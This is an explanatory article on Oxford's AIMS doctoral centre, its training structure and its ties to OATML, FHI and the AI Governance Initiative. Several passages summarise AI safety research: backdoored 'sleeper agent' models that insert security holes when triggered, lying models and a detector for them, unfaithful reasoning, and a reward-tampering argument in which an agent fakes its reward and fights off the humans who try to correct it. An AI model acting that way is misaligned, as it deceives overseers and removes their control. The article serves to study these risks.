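# Oxford's AIMS doctoral centre and its links to AI safety research at Oxford

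## The AIMS training centre and the Oxford groups around it

The Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, or AIMS, is a four-year doctoral programme at the University of Oxford. The Departments of Engineering Science and Computer Science run it jointly. It opened in 2014 to train researchers in machine learning, robotics, sensor systems and verification (proving that a system meets its requirements). Its students earn a DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD.

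AIMS is a doctoral training centre, not an AI safety centre. Its students have mapped floods from satellite images and built tracking tags for sea turtles. But some have worked on the risks of advanced AI, often with Oxford groups outside the programme, and some went on to jobs in AI safety or governance. It is less clear whether Oxford led them to that work or mainly supported people who had already chosen it. The answer depends largely on how AIMS admits students and when they must commit to a supervisor.

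### Money, size and directors

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a British scheme that uses public research money to fund doctoral students in cohorts. Applicants for a conventional DPhil usually approach a supervisor, agree a topic and then look for funding. A CDT admits a group of students at once, pays them, and teaches them together before any of them starts a thesis. The public money for AIMS comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the national funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). CDTs are now common in AI, and UKRI put £117 million into 12 doctoral training centres in a single investment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*.

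AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2018/19* (2019) reports that five years after the first intake, AIMS had 62 full-time students and had just won funding for a further 8.5 years. According to the same review, EPSRC covered all or half of the cost for eleven of the 17 students who joined in 2018, and companies or university scholarships paid wholly or partly for the other six. More companies have signed up since, including Amazon Web Services in 2020 and Sony and Microsoft in 2023/24. Students who pay home fees and enter in October 2026 receive £31,000 a year, £10,000 above the UKRI minimum, under a pilot described in AIMS CDT's *Study Here*. The pilot tests whether better pay makes a doctorate competitive with a first job in industry.

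The directors' foreword to AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2019/20* reports more than 200 applications for about a dozen places. Later reviews reprint that foreword unchanged, so the figure applies only to 2020. AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2020/21* reports more than 250 applications the following year, and AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2024/2025* reports more than 300. If the intake is still about a dozen, there are about 25 applicants for each place.

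Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher who has also studied which jobs automation might replace, directed AIMS from 2018/19, at first as acting director, with Alex Rogers as co-director. Both still held these roles in 2023/24. In 2024/25, Rogers was director and Xiaowen Dong was co-director.

### From the first lecture to the choice of supervisor

Students spend the first two terms taking around 16 courses, most of them a week long, with two to three hours of lectures each morning and laboratory work in the afternoon. They must successfully complete assessed work for each course to continue. The director and co-director supervise the whole year group during this time, as students do not yet have research supervisors.

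In the second half of the year, students do two mini-projects of ten to twelve weeks each, trying out a topic and a possible supervisor in each. Officially, one project is with a company and the other is with an academic from Engineering Science or Computer Science, but practice varies. Steffen Ridderbusch spent the second mini-project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on robot limbs for icy moons. A student from the 2019 cohort said that doing two projects in two different labs was what set AIMS apart.

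Students choose a main supervisor and a thesis project only at the start of the second year. Approved supervisors propose projects each year, students may propose their own, and the centre's management team vets them all. UKRI's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines & Systems*, the funder's public record of one student, therefore has a placeholder instead of a topic, with a note that the project and department will be chosen at the end of the first year. Students then do three years of research and a summer placement in an industrial lab. University of Oxford's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (EPSRC CDT)* still gives the same sequence for students who enter in October 2027.

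Guaranteed funding makes the late choice workable. In AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2021/22*, one student recalled getting to know potential advisers "without being under any pressure to secure funding". Another changed research direction after the first-year courses and thought that a regular DPhil would not have allowed it. Florian Jaeckle, one of the alumni whom AIMS CDT profiles, arrived with "very little idea" of a topic and ended up studying how to verify that neural networks withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to fool the network. AIMS publishes these comments partly to attract applicants, so they lean towards satisfied students, but they are consistent about how the first year works.

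Some students have less freedom than others because their sponsors have a subject in mind. Vitaly Kurin's Samsung studentship came "with no strings attached", but Jonathan Carter joined in 2020 with money from the healthcare company Oxehealth and a research area, non-contact health monitoring, already in place. John Belcher-Heath, who appears in AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2023/2024*, entered as an employee of his sponsor, Marine AI. Students in that position probably have much less left to decide in their second year.

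The AIMS calendar gives research groups outside the programme a chance to influence what students work on. Most AIMS students spend their first year in Oxford with an income and no thesis topic. During that year a group can invite them to a seminar or reading group, help shape a mini-project or offer a second supervisor while they are still free to choose their subject. Applicants to a conventional DPhil have usually chosen a supervisor and a subject before they arrive, so a group would have to reach them a year earlier. A group whose staff are not on the programme's list of approved supervisors has to work through an academic who is.

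### Two meanings of safety in the classroom

AIMS organises its teaching under four themes: machine learning, which it calls the "unifying core"; robotics and vision; cyber-physical systems, such as networks of sensors; and control and verification. Safety comes up under more than one theme, and the word covers two concerns. One is dependability, meaning a machine does what its specification requires. The other is the risk that an advanced AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and escapes their control.

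Dependability has the longer history at AIMS, where a module called Systems Verification was already on the timetable in 2018/19. The centre's standard example is the software controller of a self-driving car, and the question is how engineers can be sure that it will not crash. One method is model checking. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the controller, with every state it can be in and every step between states, and then a precise requirement, for instance that no sequence of steps leads to a state in which the brakes ignore a command. A program searches the reachable states. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that lead there. If it completes the search and finds none, the requirement holds for the model, which is more than any number of test drives could establish. The proof doesn't cover the car itself, and good models are hard to write because real machines mix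 discrete software steps with continuous motion and chance.

Loss of control is a different problem. For example, a language model might behave well during testing because good behaviour gets it released, and then behave differently in use. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Model checking offers little help, since nobody knows how to write "does what its developers intend" as a precise requirement on a neural network with billions of parameters. More testing does not settle the matter either, because behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

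The module with safety in its title, Autonomous Systems Safety and Governance, seems to have dealt more with applied ethics than with proofs or the control of advanced AI. AIMS first listed it in 2019/20 and kept it on every annual list up to 2024/25. The only lecturer students named in their published feedback was a Dr Veliz, very likely Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on privacy and digital ethics. The lectures began with foundations in philosophy and then applied them to digital ethics. A student in the next cohort described lectures on practical AI ethics and governance, and took some satisfaction in pushing classmates to think about the ethics of their funding sources. The evidence for the module's content is thin, since it comes from two student comments on a course that ran for years.

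The module Cooperative AI: Foundations and Frontiers came three years later. It was not listed for 2021/22 and first appears in AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2022/23*. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are good for all of them when their interests partly conflict, and it draws heavily on game theory. It is relevant to safety because agents can cause harm together even if each one works as specified. In 2022/23 the module ran beside an older one, Computational Game Theory, which was no longer listed a year later. Student feedback identifies the lecturer only as Christian. One student found the content "quite generalist" and less about AI than expected, but enjoyed the interdisciplinary discussion.

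*AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) sets out a five-day course on controlling advanced AI, held in October 2025 at the start of the academic year. The lectures were open to all Oxford students, and the laboratory sessions were reserved for AIMS. The first lab dealt with specification gaming, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. An AIMS team had seen a harmless example at the Oxford Mathematics Festival, where a child discovered that the virtual cars in the team's racing game could win by going backwards. Later labs covered training on human feedback and activation patching, a technique that swaps internal signals between runs of a language model to find out which of them produce a given answer. To pass, AIMS students had to write 1,500 words on one way in which alignment can fail. The guest lecturers on the programme included Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda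 of Google DeepMind and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The course may have replaced Autonomous Systems Safety and Governance. AIMS CDT's undated *CDT Taught Modules* lists Systems Verification and Cooperative AI but neither of the other two.

### The four groups

Two of the Oxford groups in this section belong to the departments that run AIMS, and their academics can supervise AIMS doctorates. Yarin Gal has led Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), a research group in Computer Science, since the late 2010s. The group develops machine-learning methods, especially ones that let a model estimate how uncertain its own predictions are, and applies them in other sciences. AIMS students can write their whole thesis there, as Kelsey Doerksen did with research on satellite data and disaster preparedness.

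The Oxford Robotics Institute (ORI) is part of Engineering Science and builds autonomous machines, from driverless cars to legged robots. It grew out of the Mobile Robotics Group while Kevin Judd, who joined AIMS in 2015, was a student there. Nick Hawes directed it in 2022/23. Its researchers have taught the first-year robotics week, so they meet each cohort early. This led at least one student, Chia-Man Hung, from the practicals to a mini-project and then a thesis at the institute.

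The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, outside both departments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed in April 2024. It studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. FHI could not admit students to doctorates in engineering or computer science, but it could fund them or take on students enrolled elsewhere in Oxford as "DPhil affiliates". This role appears in the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond*, the profile of a computer scientist who works on safety among interacting agents.

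The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is the youngest of the four. It is part of the interdisciplinary Oxford Martin School and is led by Trager, a political scientist. It studies how societies should govern AI, including technical AI governance, which means developing tools that help to make or enforce rules, such as methods for auditing a model. AIGI does not admit doctoral students itself, but it does more than fund them. For the first joint studentship with AIMS, starting in October 2025, AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* names only Osborne as supervisor. The notice of the same title for October 2026 lists Trager alongside Osborne and offers the student a joint policy supervisor from AIGI as well as an affiliation.

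AIMS students can now also find supervision on the control of advanced AI within Engineering Science. Fazl Barez, who taught the 2025 course, leads the Technical Safety and Governance (TSG) Lab there, according to University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*. The lab accepts doctoral students through AIMS and through the two departments' own programmes. Studentships in technical AI governance, which the lab lists with a link to AIGI, can fund students on any of these routes. University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) also advertises an AIGI-funded staff post in the Technical AI Governance programme at Engineering Science.

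## Supervisors and joint papers at OATML and the Oxford Robotics Institute

Yarin Gal has supervised at least eight AIMS students at OATML. AIMS CDT's *Our Students* lists them by cohort: Tim Rudner and Lewis Smith (2017), Andreas Kirsch and Panagiotis Tigas (2018), Jan Brauner (2019), Lisa Schut (2020), and Gunshi Gupta and Shreshth Malik (2021). Two students from the 2023 cohort, Yoav Gelberg and Yonatan Gideoni, have since joined the group. OATML names AIMS as one of its students' funding sources.

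Some of the eight had more than one supervisor. Yee Whye Teh co-supervised Rudner, according to OATML's *Tim G. J. Rudner* page, and Stephen Roberts co-supervises Malik. Gupta's personal website lists Rudner as a co-supervisor alongside Gal, so one AIMS student went on to help supervise another.

Gal's influence on what they studied varied. Smith came to AIMS from physics with a general interest in machine intelligence, and thanks Gal in the acknowledgements of the thesis *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2022) for "shaping and refining the course of my research". Schut had already worked at OATML as a research assistant (OATML, *Lisa Schut*). Kirsch's introductory profile at AIMS already mentions Bayesian deep learning, OATML's speciality, and the ethics and safety of AI. For Schut and Kirsch, the free choice of supervisor in the first year probably confirmed a direction they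 had already taken.

### How a model can report its uncertainty

An image classifier that has learned only cats and dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other, often with a high score. The score does not show that neither answer makes sense. In the *Introduction* to a doctoral thesis on the problem, Gal wrote that people may be unable to tell whether a model "is making sensible predictions or just guessing at random". Gal also argued that this information can be obtained from existing networks without changing them. One way to get it is to run the same network several times, switching off a different random set of its internal units each time, and compare the answers.

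Suppose a network examines two eye scans, four times each, and gives the probability of disease. For scan A it answers 50% every time. For scan B it answers 99%, 99%, 1% and 1%. The average is 50% for both, so a doctor who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, helps to separate them. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

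Entropy equals 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when it is 50:50. The disagreement between runs is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers. Scan A gives 1 − 1 = 0. The runs all rate the scan as ambiguous, and more training would probably not help. Scan B gives 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Each run gives a nearly certain answer, but the answers conflict, which suggests that the network has seen too few scans like this one.

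Researchers call ambiguity in the data aleatoric uncertainty and gaps in what the model has learned epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch's AIMS-funded thesis, *Advancing deep active learning & data subset selection*, first separates the two, then addresses which examples a network should learn from. If an expert has time to label only one of the two scans, it should be scan B, because that label would fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

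Uncertainty estimates can make AI safer by letting a diagnostic system refer an unfamiliar scan to a doctor, or a driverless car slow down when it does not recognise what is ahead. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked on making these estimates reliable enough to use. Bayesian methods often assign probabilities to a network's internal weights, which mean little by themselves. Rudner and colleagues instead assigned them to the functions that the network could compute, and so to its possible predictions. They reported state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates and good results on a safety-critical task in medical diagnosis. Brauner's doctoral project also had a medical aim and treated safety as dependability. Oxford Cancer's *Jan Brauner* describes that aim as safe and robust AI for cancer patients.

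OATML has since applied the idea to language models. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and two colleagues published a way to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their method runs the same question through a model several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. If nine answers out of ten share a meaning, the entropy is about 0.5 bits. If all ten differ, it is 3.3 bits, and the answers are probably hallucinations. The method takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Schut and Malik helped write a paper on semantic entropy probes, which OATML's page *Shreshth Malik* summarises. A probe estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer, which removes almost all the extra computation.

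The next AIMS student to work on this may start in October 2027. AIMS CDT's *Industry studentships* advertises a fully funded place under Gal, joint with the software company MathWorks, on uncertainty in code that language models write. The student will look for ways to measure a model's confidence in its code, and check that confidence against whether the code compiles and whether it does what the user wanted. Applications close on 27 January 2027.

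### The COVID-19 study

The best-known paper by AIMS students at OATML estimates how much various government measures slowed the spread of COVID-19. Brauner and Mrinank Sharma both joined AIMS in 2019, so the pandemic began in their first year, before they had to settle on a thesis. They wrote the paper with Sören Mindermann and others, and published it in *Science* in 2021.

Of these three, Brauner and Sharma were AIMS students. Mindermann took a doctorate under Gal, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*, but does not appear on the AIMS student list. Sharma, who was not Gal's student, names Tom Rainforth, Eric Nalisnick and Teh as supervisors in an early profile. OATML's *Group Members* lists Rainforth as an associate member, so Sharma had an indirect link to the group.

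The team recorded when European and other countries introduced each measure between January and the end of May 2020, and linked those dates to national counts of cases and deaths. Models of this kind centre on the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Each measure multiplies R by some factor. In an invented example, R starts at 3. A measure that cuts transmission by 40% brings it down to 1.8, and a second that cuts it by 30% brings it to 1.26. A third that cuts it by 25% brings it to 0.95, and the epidemic shrinks because R is below 1.

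The researchers inferred the factors from the course of the epidemic. This was possible because countries acted at different times and in different orders. If every government had closed schools and shops on the same day, no model could have separated the two effects. The team used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each factor, and the ranges are wide where the data cannot separate two measures. The model was also hierarchical, meaning it combined data from all the countries while allowing for differences between them.

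Closing all schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing face-to-face businesses each reduced transmission considerably, according to the summary in OATML's *Jan Brauner*. Adding a stay-at-home order had a comparatively small further effect. A government that had already closed most of the places where people meet had fewer contacts left to prevent, so the result does not show that a stay-at-home order would do little on its own.

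Researchers doing a study like this can also mistake voluntary caution for the effect of a rule, because people often change their behaviour before a government tells them to. Members of the same team dealt with that problem in a later study of masks, led by Gavin Leech and published in *PNAS* in 2022. They found that official mandates were a poor guide to how many people wore masks, so they used reported mask wearing instead. Their data covered 92 regions and included a survey of 20 million people, and they found that masks reduced transmission. For the second wave in Europe, the researchers collected more detailed records of government measures in 114 regions of seven countries, and had two people enter most of the data separately to catch errors.

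According to OATML, the *Science* paper was once among the seven most linked and discussed in the journal's history, and Brauner presented the work to the UK Cabinet Office and to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. The study was not about AI safety, but several of its authors later worked together on AI. In 2022 Mindermann, Brauner, Sharma, Kirsch and Gal were among the researchers who published a method that speeds up training by skipping examples that a network has already learned, that are too noisy to learn from or that matter little for the task. Brauner's thesis, which AIMS CDT lists among those of its alumni, covers both fields, and its title begins "From Public Health to AI Safety".

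### Catching a language model in a lie

Semantic entropy cannot catch a false answer that a model gives consistently, because a model that repeats the same falsehood ten times scores zero, just like one that repeats the same truth. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and seven colleagues, deals with this case. The eight included Gal, Mindermann and Brauner, who was the only AIMS student among them. In the paper, a false statement counts as a lie if the model demonstrably "knows" the truth, for example because it answers correctly when not instructed to lie.

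After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, without examining the suspect statement itself. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then turns the answers into a probability that the model lied. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a score s, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For instance, if three answers contribute 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. Researchers set how much each answer counts by fitting the formula to examples in which they know whether the model lied. Once trained, the detector needs neither access to the model's internal workings nor the true answer.

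Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector only on cases where they had told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to lie in answer to factual questions. According to the abstract that OATML reproduces, the detector was highly accurate and also worked in situations outside its training. These included other language models, models that researchers had trained to lie, lies that tell users what they want to hear, and lies that arose when a model played a salesperson. This range is the best evidence that the detector responds to something general about how these models behave after a lie. But GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a more capable model might also recognise the follow-up questions as a test and answer them as an honest model would.

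*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a later paper led by Evan Hubinger with Sharma, Brauner and Mindermann among its authors, points to another difficulty. It describes models that the researchers trained to deceive. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Although the paper did not test the lie detector, it shows where one could fail. If testers leave the year at 2023, the model writes secure code, and there is no lie to ask follow-up questions about.

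Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable alternative. In a 2023 study co-authored by Brauner, Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' step-by-step reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answers changed. Sometimes the answers changed a great deal and sometimes hardly at all, so the stated reasoning had not always determined them. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

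These papers and other work at OATML are about the control of advanced AI as well as its dependability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* article with Brauner and Mindermann as the last two of its 25 authors, warns of an irreversible loss of human control and proposes research and regulation to prevent it. In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce appointed Gal as its research director, as OATML reported at the time. Gal also worked with the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute on openly downloadable language models. The collaborators filtered harmful knowledge out of the training data, and the models resisted later attempts to put it back, according to Christ Church's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025). An AIMS student who chose Gal as a supervisor could therefore move from research on uncertainty to research on the risks of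 advanced AI without leaving the group.

### The Oxford Robotics Institute

Four alumni describe their time at ORI for AIMS CDT, and two of them, Chia-Man Hung and Rowan Border, single out the first-year robotics week. Hung came to the institute through that week and a mini-project, then wrote a thesis on robots that handle objects using camera images. Ioannis Havoutis and Ingmar Posner supervised the thesis. Hung also took part in two international robotics competitions. Border went on to study how a robot should choose the next position from which to scan an object to build a complete 3D model, and stayed at ORI as a postdoctoral researcher.

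The other two do not mention the robotics week. Kevin Judd already knew that robotics was the goal and found the courses useful for their breadth. Oliver Bartlett joined Posner after the first year to work on off-road driving, and left with a master's degree by research but stayed at the institute to organise its trials and projects. Jacques Cloete, Alex Goldie and Harry Mead had been interns at ORI before AIMS admitted them.

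Safety at ORI mostly means that a robot should not crash, fall or hurt anyone. Judd worked on estimating the motion of everything a robot's camera sees, so that the robot can move safely through a busy place. Siddhant Gangapurwala, who joined AIMS in 2017, used classical control theory to supervise machine learning on flying and four-legged robots. Learned controllers can cope with movements that are hard to program by hand, but they are difficult to check. A conventional controller has known properties, so it can limit what the learned part does.

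Another ORI project starts from the same idea as OATML's research. In *About*, a doctoral student at the institute who is not on the AIMS list describes several years of work on uncertainty estimates for the safe use of robots. The student and colleagues developed ways to train networks to be either accurate and confident or clearly uncertain. A network that is confident but wrong is dangerous because the robot will act on the mistake.

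Research on formal guarantees seems to come more from elsewhere in Oxford. According to AIMS CDT, Cloete published a paper in 2025 with Nikolaus Vertovec and the verification specialist Alessandro Abate on certified safety for robots and other systems that learn by trial and error. Cloete's paper with Havoutis that year was about how robots can adapt while handling objects.

The AIMS student profiles and alumni accounts document no link between ORI and research on existential risk. None of the four alumni mentions existential risk, and the AIMS students whose profiles show an interest in it do not mention ORI. Short profiles would not record every seminar or informal collaboration, so a minor link is possible. But the research that AIMS students describe at ORI is about the dependability of particular machines, and a student who wanted to work on the control of advanced AI had a much clearer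 route through OATML.

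## Scholarships, affiliations and reading groups at FHI and the AI Governance Initiative

FHI supported AIMS students with funding and office space because, unlike OATML, it could not offer them a main supervisor. In 2018 it launched scholarships for people about to start a DPhil at Oxford, with up to eight awards for entry in 2019. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, scholars would receive full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to join its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year research training scheme. They did not need a supervisor connected to FHI, so an AIMS student could hold a scholarship while working with an engineer or computer scientist.

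Candidates first applied to an Oxford department by its January deadline. After the departments made their offers, FHI invited recommended candidates to apply for the scholarship. FHI wanted research that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, so AIMS applicants had to show an interest in such questions before their first-year courses began. The scholarships were therefore better suited to supporting that interest than to creating it.

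In February 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, by then FHI's most important funder, recommended a further $939,263 for doctoral places (*Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*). *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history written from inside the institute by Anders Sandberg (2024), describes about 40 staff at FHI's peak, shortly before the pandemic, with desks in every conceivable space and standing room only at research meetings. A desk there was also valuable to a doctoral student, who would have met people working on AI safety every day.

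### Scholars and affiliates

FHI paid its DPhil scholars. DPhil affiliates also had a formal tie to the institute, but their funding could come from elsewhere. Public records show one AIMS student as a scholar and one as an affiliate.

The scholar was Jan Brauner, who joined AIMS in 2019, the first year of the scheme. OATML names Cancer Research UK and the FHI scholarship programme as Brauner's funders. Brauner had trained in medicine, but the profile on the AIMS student list already gives AI safety as a main research interest, alongside medical uses of AI. FHI's archived website lists the COVID-19 study Brauner led among the institute's key papers.

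The affiliate was Ondrej Bajgar, who came to AIMS from FHI. Bajgar had first spent three years as a research scientist at IBM Watson, working on text understanding and dialogue systems. In a profile for AIMS CDT, Bajgar explains that the move to FHI came from worries about the long-term safety of AI. Bajgar spent two years there as a senior research scholar, studying whether developers could share solutions to AI safety problems and whether those solutions could form a basis for global regulation.

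Bajgar was one of the first ten people to complete the Research Scholars Programme. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* records that AIMS offered Bajgar a place with funding from EPSRC and DeepMind, and that FHI appointed Bajgar as a DPhil affiliate. Bajgar joined AIMS in 2020 and planned to continue some of the FHI work during the doctorate. In 2023, Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky published *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. In this case FHI did influence someone's career, but before AIMS was involved. AIMS then provided technical training and a doctorate, and the affiliation let Bajgar keep in touch with former colleagues.

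There may have been others. Sandberg recalls scholars in engineering, computer science, law, clinical medicine and zoology, but does not name them. The AIMS profiles are a poor guide, because students seem to have written most of them around the time they arrived. Brauner's does not mention the FHI scholarship, and Bajgar's is the only one on the list that mentions FHI.

### Maike Osborne and the reward-tampering paper

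FHI was also linked to Maike Osborne, the former AIMS director, who appears as Michael Osborne in older documents. The link began in 2011 with the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Sandberg describes as an FHI project. The programme included Osborne's research on automation with the economist Carl Frey, which led to the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk. Sandberg calls this claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

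Sandberg also lists Osborne among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament invited to speak, but gives no job titles, so Osborne's formal position at the institute is unclear. The same list includes Michael Cohen, who was then a doctoral student in Engineering Science but is not on the AIMS student list. In 2022 Cohen, Osborne and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind published *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent would probably interfere with the process that supplies its reward.

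Their main example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out from experience whether reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The two have always been the same, so the agent's past experience fits both explanations equally well.

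The agent can test whether the camera is what counts by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 0.6 a day, expects to run for another 1,000 days, and thinks there is only a 1% chance that the camera is what counts. If the test succeeds, it gains an extra 0.4 a day. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, while a failed test loses at most one day's reward, or 0.6, so the test is worth trying. If it succeeds, the agent can earn the maximum every day, whatever happens to the world.

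The agent then has a reason to protect this arrangement. People who notice the paper will want to remove it, and the agent can reduce that risk by stopping them and by securing more energy and equipment. More protection always makes its reward slightly safer. People need some of the same resources to live, so a conflict with a much more capable agent could be fatal for humanity.

In this argument, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about the world, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. They also assume that it can take actions that would give it control of its reward, and that it can outwit people who try to stop it. They also discuss designs that might avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people instead of planning for long-term reward.

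The AI safety researcher Alex Turner challenged a related assumption in an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and that the trained system need not seek reward itself. A program rewarded for getting out of mazes might learn to head for exits and ignore the camera. This argument is a good reason not to apply the conclusion to every system that learns from reward, but it is weaker against agents that predict their future reward and plan to increase it, which are the ones Cohen and colleagues analysed.

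### James Fox and causal models of games

James Fox joined AIMS in 2019 with an interest in existential risk. Fox had already worked for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Sandberg regards as a sibling of FHI. *James Fox* (University of Oxford) names Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge as supervisors and describes Fox's motivation as building "safe, scalable, and beneficial AI systems".

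Fox was linked to FHI through joint research. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) has six authors, including Fox, both supervisors, Ryan Carey of FHI and Lewis Hammond, an FHI DPhil affiliate. It combines game theory with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The researchers added each agent's decisions, payoffs and decision rules to the diagrams. This lets them separate the effects of a change that agents know about when they choose their strategies from those of a change that comes later.

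Suppose an AI developer can test a model properly at a cost of 2, or skip the tests and risk a fine of 10 if an inspector checks. If inspectors check 10% of models, the expected fine is 1, so the developer skips the tests. If the inspectors secretly raise the rate to 30%, the developer still skips the tests, and they catch three times as many violations. If they announce the increase first, the developer's expected fine rises to 3, so testing becomes cheaper and the model ends up safer. A diagram that leaves out how the developer decides would not show this difference.

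The same method can help researchers ask how an AI system would respond to a new safeguard it knows about. FHI provided Fox with collaborators in an area where the two supervisors already worked, so the research did not depend on the institute alone.

### How the FHI route closed

The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, according to Future of Humanity Institute. The first scholars had started only about a year earlier. FHI could no longer seek new money for students, and it gradually lost the researchers they would have joined. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

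Open Philanthropy had granted FHI £13.3 million in 2018, so a lack of money was not the main difficulty. Sandberg reports that much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed the freeze. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg acknowledges that the history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty might well describe the dispute differently.

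It is unclear when FHI awarded its last doctoral scholarship. Existing students could still finish despite the freeze, and Brauner completed the doctorate in 2024. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after which AIMS students could no longer obtain a scholarship, affiliation or desk there.

### The joint studentships with AIGI

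AIGI has since formed a more direct link with AIMS than FHI did through its scholarships, which were for doctoral students across the university. AIGI and AIMS jointly advertise a place, and the student belongs to both from the start. Osborne again connects the two, as he co-directs AIGI with Robert Trager.

The two centres have advertised a studentship for each October from 2025 to 2027, always for the same project, "Advancing Technical AI Governance and Safety". Each offer includes full course fees, a stipend, an affiliation with AIGI and a policy supervisor from the initiative. According to AIMS CDT, Osborne and Trager are again the named supervisors for the 2027 place, and applications close on 27 January 2027.

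The studentship is part of a larger programme in technical AI governance at AIGI. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a four-year Open Philanthropy grant of £4,251,555, awarded in March 2025, to set up the programme. The grant is several times what Open Philanthropy gave for FHI's doctoral places in 2020, but it also pays for postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics.

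Students in the programme have one supervisor from Engineering Science or Computer Science and another who works on governance, policy or law. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Why TAIG?* also promises each student a computing budget. They can work on methods for evaluating models, technical standards, information security and the governance of AI computing infrastructure, among other subjects.

Applicants for the joint place have to accept its general subject before they start, so they have less freedom than AIMS normally gives its first-year students. The project is still broad, covering methods for detecting bias in data, letting outsiders audit a model without exposing private information, and verifying how a developer trained a model.

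### Checking a training run

Suppose several countries agree that no developer may train a model on certain dangerous data. A developer hands over a finished model and a record of how it was trained. An inspector wants to verify the record but cannot practically repeat the whole run, which may have taken months on thousands of chips.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in 2023. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and records the data used between snapshots. The developer gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, which makes it practically impossible to swap in a different one later. The inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the one at the end.

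If the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 20 of them, an inspector who repeats 100 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry. This takes about a tenth of the original computation. But if the developer has falsified only one interval, the chance falls to 10%, so random checks are much better at catching extensive cheating than a single brief violation.

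A doctoral student could also work on other difficulties. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the inspector has to allow for small mismatches, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within that margin. Developers are also reluctant to give outsiders their weights and data, which are commercially valuable. Even a perfect record of one run wouldn't show whether the developer had done a second run on undeclared chips, so an inspector would also need a way to find out which chips exist and what they are doing.

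### Who holds the studentships

Oxford Martin AIGI's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) announces seven new doctoral students in technical AI governance. Two of them, Avi Semler and Evžen Wybitul, are on the AIMS list for 2025. The other five are not, so AIMS is only one of several ways into the programme. Neither AIGI nor AIMS names the holder of the 2025 joint studentship. It may be Semler or Wybitul, but their affiliations alone do not show who funds them. The AIMS list does not yet include anyone who started in 2026.

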